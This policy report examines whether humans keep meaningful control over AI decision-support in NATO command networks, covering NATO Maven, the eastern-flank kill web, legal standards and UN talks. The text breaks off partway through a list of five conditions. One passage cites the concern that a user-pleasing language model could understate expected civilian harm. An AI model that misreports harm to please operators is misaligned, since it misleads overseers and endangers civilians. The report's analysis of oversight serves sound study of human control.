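# Human control of AI in allied military command networks, and whether it can survive faster decisions

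## What is a multinational command network, and what does AI do in it?

A multinational command network is the set of computers, data links and agreed standards through which the armed forces of several states see the same events and receive orders from a common headquarters. It supports both command, which is a commander's authority to give orders, and control, which is the means of checking whether units carry them out and correcting them when they do not. Within one army, both follow a single chain of command. NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European states, has its own headquarters but very few forces of its own. Its members lend it units for an operation, on conditions each member sets. The network therefore has to carry data and orders between armies that bought different equipment, guard their secrets under different rules and answer to different governments.

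NATO has been adding AI to this network since 2025. "AI" here covers programs that pick out vehicles in aerial images, programs that match one report with another, and language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. An AI decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses data and proposes actions, but formally leaves the decision to a person. This report calls anything the system proposes (a target, an action, a plan) a proposal, and the person who must consent to it the approver.

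### The shared picture

Officers in a headquarters work from a common operational picture, a map on which everyone sees the same friendly units, enemy units and events. Software helps decide which objects appear on it. *NATO's digital arsenal*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, gives the example of Link 16, a data link that allied forces use to exchange positions and targets. Link 16 carries only confirmed tracks of objects such as aircraft or vehicles, because raw radar echoes would have overwhelmed the computers of the 1990s. Each radar's own software must first turn its echoes, which engineers call plots, into tracks. It discards as clutter anything it cannot confidently identify, so allies cannot combine faint echoes from their radars that might together have revealed a drone.

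Newer command systems collect raw data and combine it centrally. ECFR's model is Ukraine's Delta, which combines drone footage, radar returns and intercepted signals from every branch of the armed forces. Other European armies cannot simply copy it. A French radar, for example, may be unable to pass raw data to an Israeli command system simply because their manufacturers wrote separate closed programs. NATO's older remedy, Federated Mission Networking, grew out of the same problem in Afghanistan. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, chief of AI in the NATO team that runs the alliance's new software, described it as a decade of slow, hard progress in an interview for *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, from the military communications association AFCEA. He was also making the case for his own, faster project. The underlying secure networks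 are still fragmented too. NCIA, the agency that buys and runs NATO's information technology, is merging several NATO Secret networks into one environment for 32 locations and plans to accept the finished system at the end of 2027.

Combining several states' raw sensor data in one place creates both an opportunity to use AI and a need for it. No staff is large enough to look through all the data, so software has to choose what people see.

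### The decision cycle, and where the person stands in it

The picture feeds a decision cycle, the sequence from observing something to acting on it and observing the result. The best-known version comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, who divided it into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting means using training, experience and other knowledge to make sense of an observation, as when a radar operator sees a blip and judges that it is an airliner off its route. Boyd argued that the side that completes the cycle faster, and with a better grasp of events, leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed. Much of the military interest in speed goes back to him.

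Boyd gave orientation the most weight. In his 1990s diagram, an arrow runs back from orientation to observation, because expectations affect what people look for. Another skips the decision stage and runs from orientation to action, for cases where a trained person simply knows what to do.

An AI decision-support system does much of its work in the "orient" stage, where it makes sense of sensor data by matching reports, identifying objects and writing summaries. It also does some observing, such as finding a vehicle in an image, and comes close to deciding when it ranks possible responses. The approver still makes the decision, but about an event the system has already interpreted. The worry about human control starts here, because the approver may have had no part in forming the view on which the decision rests.

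Military writers use three phrases to describe the person's position. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can step in. The practical difference between the first two appears when the person does nothing, perhaps because she has forty other messages or has lost her connection. In that case, the guns fire if she is on the loop but not if she is in it.

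The phrases fit single steps better than whole systems, since one system can need a person's consent to fire but not to classify a truck as a target. Official statements often don't say which step they mean. Major Ben Schiff, who manages part of the eastern-flank network described below, was fairly exact. He said software should take over the dull hours of a drone's flight while people decide what it hits, according to a Politico report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV. Lubecke was vaguer, telling AFCEA that in the warfare he expects, machines must pass data straight to machines and "the human can only get involved when they have to". The two officers agree if "have to" covers every strike, but Lubecke did not say whether it does.

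### NATO Maven

NATO's main AI decision-support system is the Maven Smart System NATO, or NATO Maven, which the American software company Palantir built. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* recounts that Google, the first contractor, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir later built the Maven Smart System that American forces use, and NATO bought its own version for Allied Command Operations, the part of NATO that plans and runs its operations. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) says the purchase became final on 25 March 2025, only six months after NATO had outlined what it wanted. When NATO bought the system, NCIA named its purposes as intelligence fusion and targeting, battlespace awareness and planning, and faster decision-making.

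In *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research*, Lieutenant Colonel Amanda Gustave, chief data officer at SHAPE, the headquarters of Allied Command Operations in Belgium, lists the member states, NATO's own command and force structures, and open-source information as data sources. Her diagram also names commercial suppliers such as Janes and Dataminr. NCIA reported that since December 2025 a NATO programme has also delivered surveillance data from national and commercial satellites to the alliance's commanders. An ontology sits above these sources. It is a model in which each record stands for a thing in the world, such as a brigade or a bridge, with its properties and its links to other things. A tank that might appear under three names in separate databases should be one object in the ontology, available to every application.

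The applications on top include the common operational picture, its counterpart for intelligence, and targeting tools. Gustave lists two language models as deployed, Mistral Small from the French company Mistral AI and Llama from the American company Meta, and NATO intends to add others.

In one of her examples, analysts take too long to read raw intelligence reports, so a language-processing program extracts the people, places and objects from them and suggests how these are related. Staff use the resulting web of linked entries to draw up an order of battle, the list of an opponent's units and equipment. Other programs clean the data. Fuzzy matching uses probabilities to judge whether two differently spelled entries refer to the same fuel truck. Imputation fills gaps in sensor data with estimates based on past patterns. Anomaly detection flags physically implausible values, such as a truck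 moving at 500 miles per hour, which may be an error or an enemy's deception.

Gustave presents these techniques for wargames, simulations and readiness planning rather than for live strikes. They still matter to anyone who later has to approve something, because the same record can contain both measured and estimated values. Her slides include a data lineage tool, which traces an entry back to its source, but a busy officer might not open it.

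NATO Maven also enforces some of the conditions that states attach to their data. In an example from Lubecke, reported by AFCEA, a state provides a commercial image marked "not for targeting". People used to have to remember such a restriction. Now a tag in the image's metadata can keep it out of the targeting tools, though someone still has to apply the right tag. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs Task Force Maven at SHAPE, has said that the system complies with NATO standards 4774 and 4778, which govern the format of such labels and how software binds them to the data. According to Lubecke, the system already combines data from NATO's joint targeting system, its intelligence services and the log of its operations centres. David told AFCEA that his team had connected 15 systems in less than a year.

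### How far NATO Maven has spread

Staff first used the Maven Smart System in an exercise, Steadfast Deterrence, in May 2025. That August more than 100 people trained at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway. The centre (2025) described the software as already "deployed across" Allied Command Operations. That overstated its reach. In March 2026 Vice Admiral James Morley said that it was running at SHAPE and at the joint headquarters in Brunssum, in the Netherlands, and that his own headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, would begin to integrate it in April or May. Rozouvan's *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*, published by the defence-intelligence company Janes, also quotes him as saying in the interview, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

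The main milestone came on 22 June 2026, when the system reached what SHAPE called "full technical operational capability" in an announcement carried in the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NCIA confirmed in a letter four days later that the software met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. Separately, NATO's Security Accreditation Board cleared it for the alliance's classified network. David took this as authority to use it for missions as well as exercises.

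Press reports have since given the milestone two other names. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* and AFCEA both dropped the word "technical". On 30 November 2026, Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* stated that NATO Maven had achieved "initial operating capability" earlier in the year, which sounds like an earlier stage than full capability.

NATO's use of "initial operating capability" for another product, a command system for land forces, helps explain the confusion. According to Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that develops new capabilities, the term confirmed that the software was installed, tested and familiar to trained staff at two main locations, with more installations to follow. By that measure, NATO Maven was complete as a product in June but not yet fully rolled out, since SHAPE presented the milestone as opening the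 way to further use across its subordinate headquarters. Forces News may have been referring to the rollout, or it may have made a mistake. SHAPE's announcement is the better evidence for the date and status, and it does not use the phrase "initial operating capability".

Neither label measures how much officers rely on the system. AFCEA reports more than 10,000 users, and by November everyone in Allied Command Operations had access. Yet David complained to Forces News of a "frozen middle" of officers of his own rank who would rather keep using PowerPoint. So a headquarters can have the software without having changed how it makes decisions.

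The role of the targeting tools is the hardest to determine. They exist, and the accreditation covers real missions. In July 2026, 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, a Ukrainian report relaying The Times, described the system as helping to track Russian troops, analyse intelligence and plan operations. These are operational tasks that use real data, but the only uses SHAPE's announcement describes are exercises, and it mentions no strike. American forces used their own Maven in the 2026 war with Iran, but that is little evidence of how a NATO headquarters would use the alliance's version.

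### The eastern-flank network and Arcadia

NATO Maven serves headquarters. Another project, the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, is meant to link sensors, weapons and command posts in the field along the borders with Russia and Belarus, from northern Finland to the Black Sea. The U.S. Army, whose engineers built the initiative's data system, wants it to let allied forces "see first, decide faster". Army Times (2025) reported that the Army and its NATO partners were bringing Palantir's Maven into the plan, so the two projects overlap.

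The network is built around what its engineers call a data backbone. Participants in a June 2026 test compared the present arrangement, in which each system needs its own connection to every other, to a telephone switchboard, and the new one to a radio channel that everybody tunes in to. Connecting a hundred systems directly to one another takes 4,950 connections, while connecting them through a common backbone takes only a hundred. In the test, the engineers took in Lithuanian radar data and sent it to Finnish devices of the kind that platoon leaders would carry, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Six states had by then joined the United States on the network, which one of its engineers said exists "for both testing and exercises".

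Another trial followed in November, when Romanian and American specialists took four days to join three radars from three manufacturers into one national air picture without altering the radars, according to Gândul's *Comandantul Armatei SUA în Europa laudă Armata Română pentru o performanță*. Developers from 12 countries also gathered at the American headquarters in Wiesbaden that autumn.

On 3 December 2026, Major General Christopher Norrie, acting commander of US Army Europe and Africa, described the goal as "One kill web, nation-to-nation across the eastern flank" (Adamowski, 2026, *US Army, European allies weaving 'nation-to-nation kill web' on NATO's eastern flank*). In a kill chain, information travels from a sensor to a decision-maker and then to a weapon. In a kill web, data from many sensors can go quickly to many weapons and their operators. A web of 200 sensors and 50 batteries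 has 10,000 possible pairings, many of which cross a national border.

Norrie said that every state is to keep ownership and control of its own data. *US Army Working To Establish Data-Sharing 'Kill Web' Across NATO's Eastern Flank* (DeCamp, 2026), published by the campaigning site Antiwar.com, quotes his speech at length. Norrie also spoke of "autonomous kill webs", in which satellites detect targets, ground robots and tethered drones locate them, and strike drones destroy them, all through one control station. He said that the Army had written these into its exercises from 2027. He was more tentative about AI that proposes responses, saying that algorithms could help to generate thousands of options for engaging targets, according to UA.News' *NATO develops data network for striking targets on eastern flank*.

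NATO is running similar experiments. In October 2026 its Allied Command Transformation held two weeks of trials in Latvia that connected secure networks, counter-drone weapons and "next-generation targeting". Lieutenant General Marcus Annibale told reporters that the last of these builds a targeting picture that several states share and offers commanders "timely, trusted, and traceable options" (Cazalet, 2026, *Destroying 9 million drones a year*). He described the whole as one chain to sense, connect, understand, decide and act, which is close to Boyd's cycle with a network added. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads the command, said the purpose was to find out which problems still needed solving.

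France is building its own system, Arcadia, partly to avoid depending on an American supplier. The French army tried it in a NATO exercise shortly before the June milestone. France's procurement agency planned to award at least some contracts by the end of 2026 and to have a version ready for field use by mid-2027, according to *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. Neither France nor Germany has adopted Maven in its national forces, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. A French brigade under NATO command could therefore see an event through Arcadia while the headquarters above it sees the same event through NATO Maven, with different models sorting the data and different summaries on screen.

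The position at the beginning of December 2026 was roughly as follows.

| System | In use | Only tested or exercised | Only announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO Maven | Combining data from NATO's systems; the shared picture; language models for searching data | Automated scripting and enemy moves in exercises | A multinational chain from sensor to weapon; use beyond Allied Command Operations |
| Eastern-flank network | No declared operational use | Passing radar data between allies; joining several radars into one air picture | AI-generated options for engaging targets; a first counter-drone capability in 2027 |
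| Arcadia | No declared operational use | One NATO exercise | A field version by mid-2027 |

The date for the counter-drone capability comes from Adamowski (2026), in *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*.

### A suspected launcher, up to the proposal

This invented example combines functions that the allies have so far mostly run separately. During a conflict, Ally A has a surveillance drone over a border district, and Ally B has an artillery battery within range. Both have connected their systems to a multinational headquarters.

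1. The drone's camera films a wooded track, where a long vehicle stands under netting. A soldier from Ally A has this video and several others on his screens. *A person looks, at the scene in general.*
2. Detection software compares the video with patterns that it learned from labelled images. It draws a box round the vehicle and attaches the label "missile launcher" with a score of 0.9. The score expresses how strongly the image resembles the launchers in the training set. It is a probability only if engineers have checked that labels with this score prove right nine times in ten. *Nobody looks.*
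3. Ally A's system adds tags that state who may use the image and for what, and sends it to the shared network. An officer wrote the rule for these tags months ago. *Nobody looks at this image.*
4. Matching software searches for other records from the same place and time. It finds a report from another source of a launcher in the district, and merges the two into a single object. A headquarters could post an analyst at this point to open the image and the report. In this example it has not. *Nobody looks.*
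5. A language model receives the merged record and writes four sentences: a suspected launcher, its position, the two supporting sources, and a warning that it may soon move. *Nobody looks.*
6. Planning software goes through the weapons on the network, removes those that are out of range, out of ammunition or closed to this use by their owners, and ranks the rest. Ally B's battery comes first. Ally B's officers entered its status that morning. *Nobody looks at this pairing of target and weapon.*
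7. A proposal appears on an officer's screen at the headquarters, with a map, the image, the summary and a recommendation to engage with Ally B's artillery. *A person looks, and it is the first time that anyone has considered this vehicle as a target.*

The allies' approval procedure determines who must now consent to the proposal. The proposal's quality depends heavily on the matching in step 4. In a made-up example, the district holds 1,000 long vehicles, of which 5 are launchers, and the detector correctly labels 90 per cent of launchers but also mislabels 2 per cent of the other vehicles as launchers. On average it will flag 4.5 launchers and about 20 harmless trucks, so a flagged vehicle has only an 18 per cent chance of being a launcher. If the second report comes from an independent source that reports 60 per cent of launchers and 3 per cent of other vehicles, then on average 2.7 launchers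 and 0.6 trucks will have both a flag and a report, and a vehicle with both has about an 82 per cent chance of being a launcher.

But if the second report came from another ally's analyst who had watched the same drone video and trusted the same label, it adds no new evidence, and the chance is still 18 per cent. The officer's screen would show one launcher and two sources in either case.

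## What makes human control meaningful?

The officer in the launcher example cannot tell whether her two sources are independent. If she clicks "accept" anyway, an official can later say truthfully that a person made the decision. People began to speak of "meaningful" human control because of cases like hers, where someone approves a decision but adds little to it.

### Where the phrase comes from

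Article 36, a small British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013. British ministers had promised that weapons would always remain under human control, and the group replied that the promise meant little unless it was clear how much control, and over what. The group called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. It is named after an article of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, that requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful.

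Heather Roff and Richard Moyes worked out the idea of meaningful human control in a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36. They started from two premises: that a machine applying force with no human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates that she should, with no clear awareness of what she is doing, does not exercise control in any substantial sense. The campaign around the phrase concerned autonomous weapons, but the second premise also covers people who approve a computer's recommendations, so the idea applied to decision support almost from the start. Roff and Moyes listed what control needs: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the surroundings; timely human judgement, with a chance to intervene; and accountability.

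Bomber crews and gunners have long relied on other people's reports to fire at targets they could not see. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre therefore argued in a 2015 primer that if most weapons in history would fail a standard of human control, that standard does not help identify what is new about AI. Under their less demanding standard, the operator must make an informed and conscious decision, and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. The armed forces must also have tested the weapon and trained her to use it.

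These lists don't explain why their elements amount to control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft, tried to explain this in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is her own. An addict who would take a drug whatever anyone told him lacks this control, even when he happens to have a good reason to take it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the test to a system of people, machines and institutions rather than a single mind, and their version has two conditions.

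- Tracking: the system as a whole responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: the outcome leads back to at least one person, somewhere in the chain of design and use, who understands what the system can do and what effects it may have, and who also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for them.

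### An approver who clicks "accept"

Tracking depends on what would have happened if the facts had been different. In the launcher example, the relevant reason is that nobody wants to shell a lorry driver. Suppose the vehicle under the netting had been a timber lorry. If the officer would have opened the drone video, seen logs and rejected the proposal, then she and the software together track that reason. If she would have accepted the proposal based on the four-sentence summary, they don't. This is true even if the vehicle really is a launcher and the strike succeeds, so a good result is weak evidence of control.

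A headquarters can easily collect the rate at which officers accept an AI system's proposals, but that rate doesn't show whether they examine them carefully. Suppose a system makes 100 proposals, of which 95 are sound. A careful officer examines them all and rejects the five bad ones, while a careless officer rejects five at random to look conscientious. Both accept 95 per cent, but the careless officer lets through, on average, 4.75 of the five bad proposals. The headquarters can tell the two officers apart only if it knows which proposals were bad, for instance because it planted false ones.

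Failures of tracing are harder to notice. The officer may not know how to interpret the score of 0.9, or that the matching software merges reports without checking their sources. The engineer who wrote the software knows both, but has never heard of this vehicle and did not agree to attack it. The commander who chose not to post an analyst at the matching step may have known the risk, or may have assumed that someone further down was checking. None of the three may have understood the outcome, though all of them contributed to it.

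Unlike Article 36, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require a person to approve each attack. An air-defence gun with a human on the loop could pass both their tests if its commander knew its error rate, confined it to a suitable place and accepted responsibility for it, while a headquarters with a human in the loop could fail both. Critics can fairly object that the phrase "the relevant moral reasons" is loose, since it does not settle whose reasons count. This is a bigger problem in a coalition, whose members may disagree about what would justify a civilian's death. The account is unfinished as a definition, but it is very useful for inspecting an approval step because it directs attention to what refusing would have required and who would have known enough to refuse.

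### What governments have promised

Official texts use neither of the philosophers' terms, and mostly avoid "meaningful" as well.

| Text | Central wording | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems |
| UK, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) | "context-appropriate human involvement" | Weapons that identify, select and attack targets |
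| NATO, Principles of Responsible Use (2021) | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility" | Every military use of AI |
| Germany, joint working paper with six other states (2022) | "appropriate human control" | Lethal weapon systems with autonomous functions |

All four rest on "appropriate", and none fixes a minimum. The nouns differ, though, and so do the duties attached to them.

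The American term is "judgment". As the U.S. Department of Defense summarised the directive, weapon systems "will be designed to allow" commanders and operators to exercise it. This is a requirement on the design, so a weapon can meet it even if a tired operator exercises no judgment. American diplomats have explained that judgment need not mean manual control of the weapon and can consist of broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. The vagueness is deliberate. According to a Congressional Research Service report cited in E-International Relations' *AI Enabled Decisions* (2022), the wording was meant to leave flexibility. Human Rights Watch (2023) counted it among the ambiguities that the Pentagon kept from the 2012 version when it could have clarified them.

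Britain's "involvement" is weaker still. Under the 2022 policy paper, it could mean supervising a system in real time or controlling it through limits set beforehand, so an officer who marks out a system's operating area in the morning is involved in what happens there at night. But the paper's ethical principles, which cover all of Britain's military AI, go further than its phrase about weapons. They require human responsibility to be clearly established and the relevant people to understand a system's outputs. A British approver using decision-support software could appeal to these principles. How much weight they will carry is uncertain, since the new British government has "doubled down on its ambitions for AI", according to *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026).

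NATO's principles have the widest reach of the four, and they apply to NATO Maven. The six principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability requires that people be able to detect unintended behaviour and disengage or switch off a system that shows it. None of the six requires a person to approve a particular decision. They also do not specify whether the responsible human is the officer at the screen, her commander or the government that lent the weapons.

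Germany uses the strongest noun, "control", in the paper it submitted with France and five other European states to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Under the paper's proposal, states would outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the rest to ensure appropriate human control. The ban would cover almost nothing, because somebody in a chain of command normally switches a weapon on. For everything else, the paper leaves "appropriate" to be worked out. The paper is also a negotiating position, not an order that a German officer could cite in a headquarters. None of the texts provides a way to decide which of these standards prevails when two apply in the same operation.

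The officer who clicks "accept" on the launcher would probably breach none of them. NATO's principle of explainability comes closest to being breached, because a merged record that hides a shared source hardly meets its standard of being "appropriately understandable". But that would be the fault of whoever built and accepted the software.

### Software that only recommends

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the official text of Directive 3000.09, sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon, in the definition reproduced by DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), engages only targets "that have been selected by an operator".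 Fire-and-forget homing missiles are an example.

Software on a headquarters server is not a weapon system under either definition. The directive's glossary counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it cues targets to its operator or ranks them by priority, so a program that ranks targets comes under the directive when engineers build it into an armed drone. But the same program can fall outside the directive if it runs in an operations centre and an officer passes its top-ranked target to a gun battery. The operations-centre version may lead to more deaths, because it can send targets to every battery on the network.

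In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that policymakers have left a critical gap by paying little attention to decision support software. Policymakers assume that the software preserves human judgment, they argue, but it structures the choice "before the human enters it". They worry that operators may check less when several analytical steps arrive as one recommendation. They also worry that a language model that has learned to please its users could understate expected civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. Researchers have seen such behaviour in experiments with advanced models, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways present it as a plausible danger for military systems, not one already observed there.

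They want the Pentagon to extend the directive in four ways. A named individual in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle. The software would keep readable records of its reasoning. Lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare", the term used in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

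The underlying argument is older than the present systems. The E-International Relations essay argues that a military decision comes out of a process, so changing part of that process changes the result before anyone formally decides.

There are good reasons for the directive's narrow scope, and for not applying its weapons rules unchanged to software that names a target and recommends striking it, but they don't justify having no binding rule for that software. The directive exists largely to prevent weapons from attacking unintended targets, and its tests suit weapons. Maps, spreadsheets and weather forecasts also shape strikes, and a rule for everything that informs an attack would either paralyse a headquarters or become a formality.

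The Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI, issued in a 2021 memo, cover such software. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress, examined how closely ten AI projects followed them, including systems for identifying targets and for tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least initial steps. Four of the ten officials said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that helps to teach the tenets had filled three of its ten approved posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But Alissa Czyz, the director of the review, said plainly that the tenets have the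 legal status of "a memo."

### Has the directive changed in 2026?

On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the memorandum as an order to speed up AI adoption that reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements.

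A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the Secretary of Defense with six questions about the revision. In the two that name AI decision support, he asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations" and who was responsible for limiting any civilian harm from such systems. He also asked whether allies had been briefed about autonomous weapons on their territory. By July, Tan (2026) was arguing in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed only an update, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved its own rules, though the panel's approval did not make them law.

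The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the January 2023 version is the latest public one and the gap remains. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without publishing it. In April it approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without public disclosure, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

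That doctrine, which bears directly on decision support, describes current practice as human in the loop, with a person initiating actions. It predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". That statement is compatible with the doctrine's prediction if the official was describing only the present, or if most steps leading to a strike do not count as critical.

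### The reply from existing law

Many lawyers and officials see less of a gap, because the law of armed conflict already binds the person who decides. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and must take feasible precautions. Under Additional Protocol I, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it accepts similar duties, and Directive 3000.09 requires people who authorise or operate the weapons it covers to follow the law of war. These duties apply whatever software the officer used, so on this view a special rule for decision support would add little and might even suggest that the ordinary duties had lapsed. The June memorandum fits this view because it places accountability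 for AI within the military chain of command, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes.

The reply is right about the duty, but it is weak where it relies on the word "feasible". Lawyers judge an attacker by what was practicable in the circumstances and by the information reasonably available at the time. An officer who has only a four-sentence summary to go on, and thirty more proposals in the queue, may have done everything feasible without checking anything.

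In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish between inherent and induced scarcity of time. Time is inherently scarce when a nuclear missile will land less than half an hour after its launch. Commanders can induce scarcity by expecting people to keep up with the rate at which software produces targets. Neither an officer nor her commander can be blamed for a missile's flight time, but someone chose the length of the queue of targets. Since the protocol binds those who plan as well as those who decide, a commander who sets a pace that rules out verification has arguably broken the duty himself, regardless of what was feasible for the officer at the screen.

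Amoroso and colleagues conclude that existing law can already be read as requiring meaningful human control over decision support, but they still want states to write the requirement down, in a treaty or, failing that, in national doctrine and military manuals. That seems better than relying on a general duty. A court can use a general duty to review a bad strike, but a headquarters can't get from it a figure for how many proposals one person may handle in an hour, and an approver who wants to slow down has no specific rule to cite.

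Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, distrusts the legal framing altogether. She argues that responsibility in war remains a human affair and that people who ask only what would make an instrument legally compliant overlook whether their present choices are leading to a more violent future. That question matters especially for decision support, because a system could make every strike lawful and still multiply the number of strikes.

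### Where the international talks stand

The main talks concern autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. A group of governmental experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report lists elements for a future instrument but leaves open whether it would be binding. Earlier drafts from the group's chair used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the British term "context-appropriate" with the American "judgement" and the German "control".

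The parties met for their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, had urged them to grant a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, and blamed earlier stalemate on states that exploited the consensus rule. The parties instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding text was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a UN resolution the month before in which 163 states had called for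 negotiations.

Even the instrument that campaigners hope for would probably not cover decision-support systems. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) describes the weapons it would cover as selecting and engaging targets "without human intervention in those functions", and a person's click to approve a target counts as human intervention. Prompt Media makes the distinction explicitly, warning readers not to confuse Israel's target-recommending systems with autonomous weapons. The definition therefore assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether a person who accepts whatever appears on the screen has selected anything. It also gives states a reason to keep a nominal approver in place, since a system with one stays outside the talks.

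The REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in The Hague in 2023, do cover decision support, because they address all military uses of AI. At the Seoul summit in 2024, some 60 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", which calls for appropriate human involvement in the development, deployment and use of military AI. Support had shrunk by the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where 35 of the 85 states present signed the declaration, by Reuters' count. Germany and Britain were among the signatories, but the United States and China were not. A separate declaration that the United States launched in 2023 explicitly names decision-support systems, but it is voluntary, as are the REAIM texts.

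The UN has begun something similar. Robin Geiss, who directs its disarmament research institute, told journalists in autumn 2026 that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in military affairs. He also announced a forum whose tasks include compiling a shared vocabulary for terms such as autonomy. kolaking's *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* contains the UN's account of his briefing. States that haven't yet agreed on terms are some way from agreeing on rules, so for at least the next two years, binding limits on decision support will have to come from existing law and from national or alliance orders.

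### Five conditions

No treaty or official text sets out what an approver needs in order to control a decision that software has prepared. The five conditions below synthesize Roff and Moyes's requirements, Horowitz and Scharre's shorter list, the tests of tracking and tracing, the work of Amoroso and colleagues on time pressure, the proposals of Rosen and Anderson-Samways, and NATO's principles. They apply to a person who approves single proposals. A commander who sets limits in advance would need a somewhat different list. An approver needs all five at once, since even an expert with perfect information cannot control a decision that must be made in four seconds. The conditions make control possible but do not guarantee it, because a person who has all five can still approve a proposal without examining it.

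1. Time. The approver has long enough to examine the proposal and to act on what she finds, counting the other proposals that are waiting. Roff and Moyes required timely judgement, and the distinction between inherent and induced scarcity shows whom to ask when there is too little of it.
2. Information. She can see what the proposal rests on, including where each source came from, which values are estimates and what the system left out. In the launcher example this would mean a plain notice that both reports came from one video.
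3. Competence. She understands the target, the law and the software well enough to recognise a bad proposal, and knows in which conditions the software tends to fail. Tracing requires this of at least one person in the chain. For someone whose task is to catch errors, it has to be the approver herself.
4. Power to refuse. A refusal stops the strike, and she can refuse without ruining her career. Tracking is impossible if "no" changes nothing. Amoroso and colleagues also describe a lopsided incentive: an operator who overrides the system takes the blame if she proves wrong, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the AI.
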